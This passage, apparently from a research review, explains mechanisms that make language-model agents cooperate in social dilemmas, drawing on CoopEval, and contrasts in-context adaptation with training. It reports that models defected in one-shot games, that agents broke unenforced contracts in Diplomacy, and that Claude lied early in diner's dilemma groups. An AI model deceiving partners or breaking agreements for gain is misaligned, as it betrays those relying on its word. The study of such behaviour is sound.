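Newer models need more than good intentions to cooperate in these games. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that all six models they tested defected throughout when they played social dilemmas only once. They then compared four ways of changing the games:

- **Repetition** has the same players meet again, with an unknown end, and shows them each other's past moves.
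- **Reputation** gives players new partners each round and shows them those partners' past interactions.
- **Mediation** lets players hand their decision to a third party whose rule they know in advance.
- **Contracts** let players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Contracts and mediation worked best. When agents played repeatedly, cooperation fell sharply if their co-players varied, which fits the problems that mixed groups had in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

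Contracts and mediation don't rely on players believing a promise. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a contract transfers 1.5 from a lone defector to the cooperator. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other player does, because defecting against a cooperator earns 1.5, less than the 2 for cooperating, and cooperating with a defector earns 1.5, more than the 1 for defecting.

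A mediator can achieve something similar without payments. It could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then earns 2 if the other player also delegates, and is no worse than defecting if the other does not. Both methods need an institution that reliably carries out the agreement. No institution enforced the non-binding contracts in Diplomacy, so agents could profit by breaking them.

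Tewolde and colleagues also used replicator dynamics to simulate what would happen if agents with higher payoffs became more common. This selection increased cooperation under the four mechanisms, but it favours defection in the original games. The result is encouraging for systems whose users replace poorly performing agents, because cooperation need not depend on everyone choosing a well-meaning model. The study didn't measure whether agents kept to their announced moves, so it doesn't show that the mechanisms make agents honest.

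### Adapting in a conversation and learning in training

The agents in these experiments adapted without changing their models' weights. Shi and colleagues' agents read their notes about the others, while Akata and colleagues' agents read the history of play. Ying and colleagues' bidders rewrote their own instructions and could carry them into later sessions. Training changes the weights, so its effects can persist after the notes and instructions are removed.

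This difference affects how long a turn to honesty lasts. In the diner's dilemma, Claude began every group by lying, because it no longer had its notes from earlier groups, and had largely stopped by the second round. An agent that often began new conversations could therefore appear to switch between deception and honesty even though its weights never changed. Keeping the notes might prevent this, at least with the same partners, but Shi and colleagues didn't test it.

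Training can push behaviour in either direction. Tewolde and colleagues cite work in which models trained to reason made less cooperative choices, and methods that fine-tune models towards moral decisions. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, ordinary reinforcement learning and opponent shaping also had opposite effects on the models. A few rounds of play can't show where such training would lead, because the model stays fixed and only the text it reads changes.

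The developers of the models in *When Agents Lie* have since released newer ones. These could lie at very different rates, especially since GPT, Claude and Llama already behaved so differently in the same games. A useful retest would run the same games with the same instructions for hundreds of rounds and track each group separately. Turning off the notes partway through would show whether any switching came from adaptation or from a rule the model already followed.
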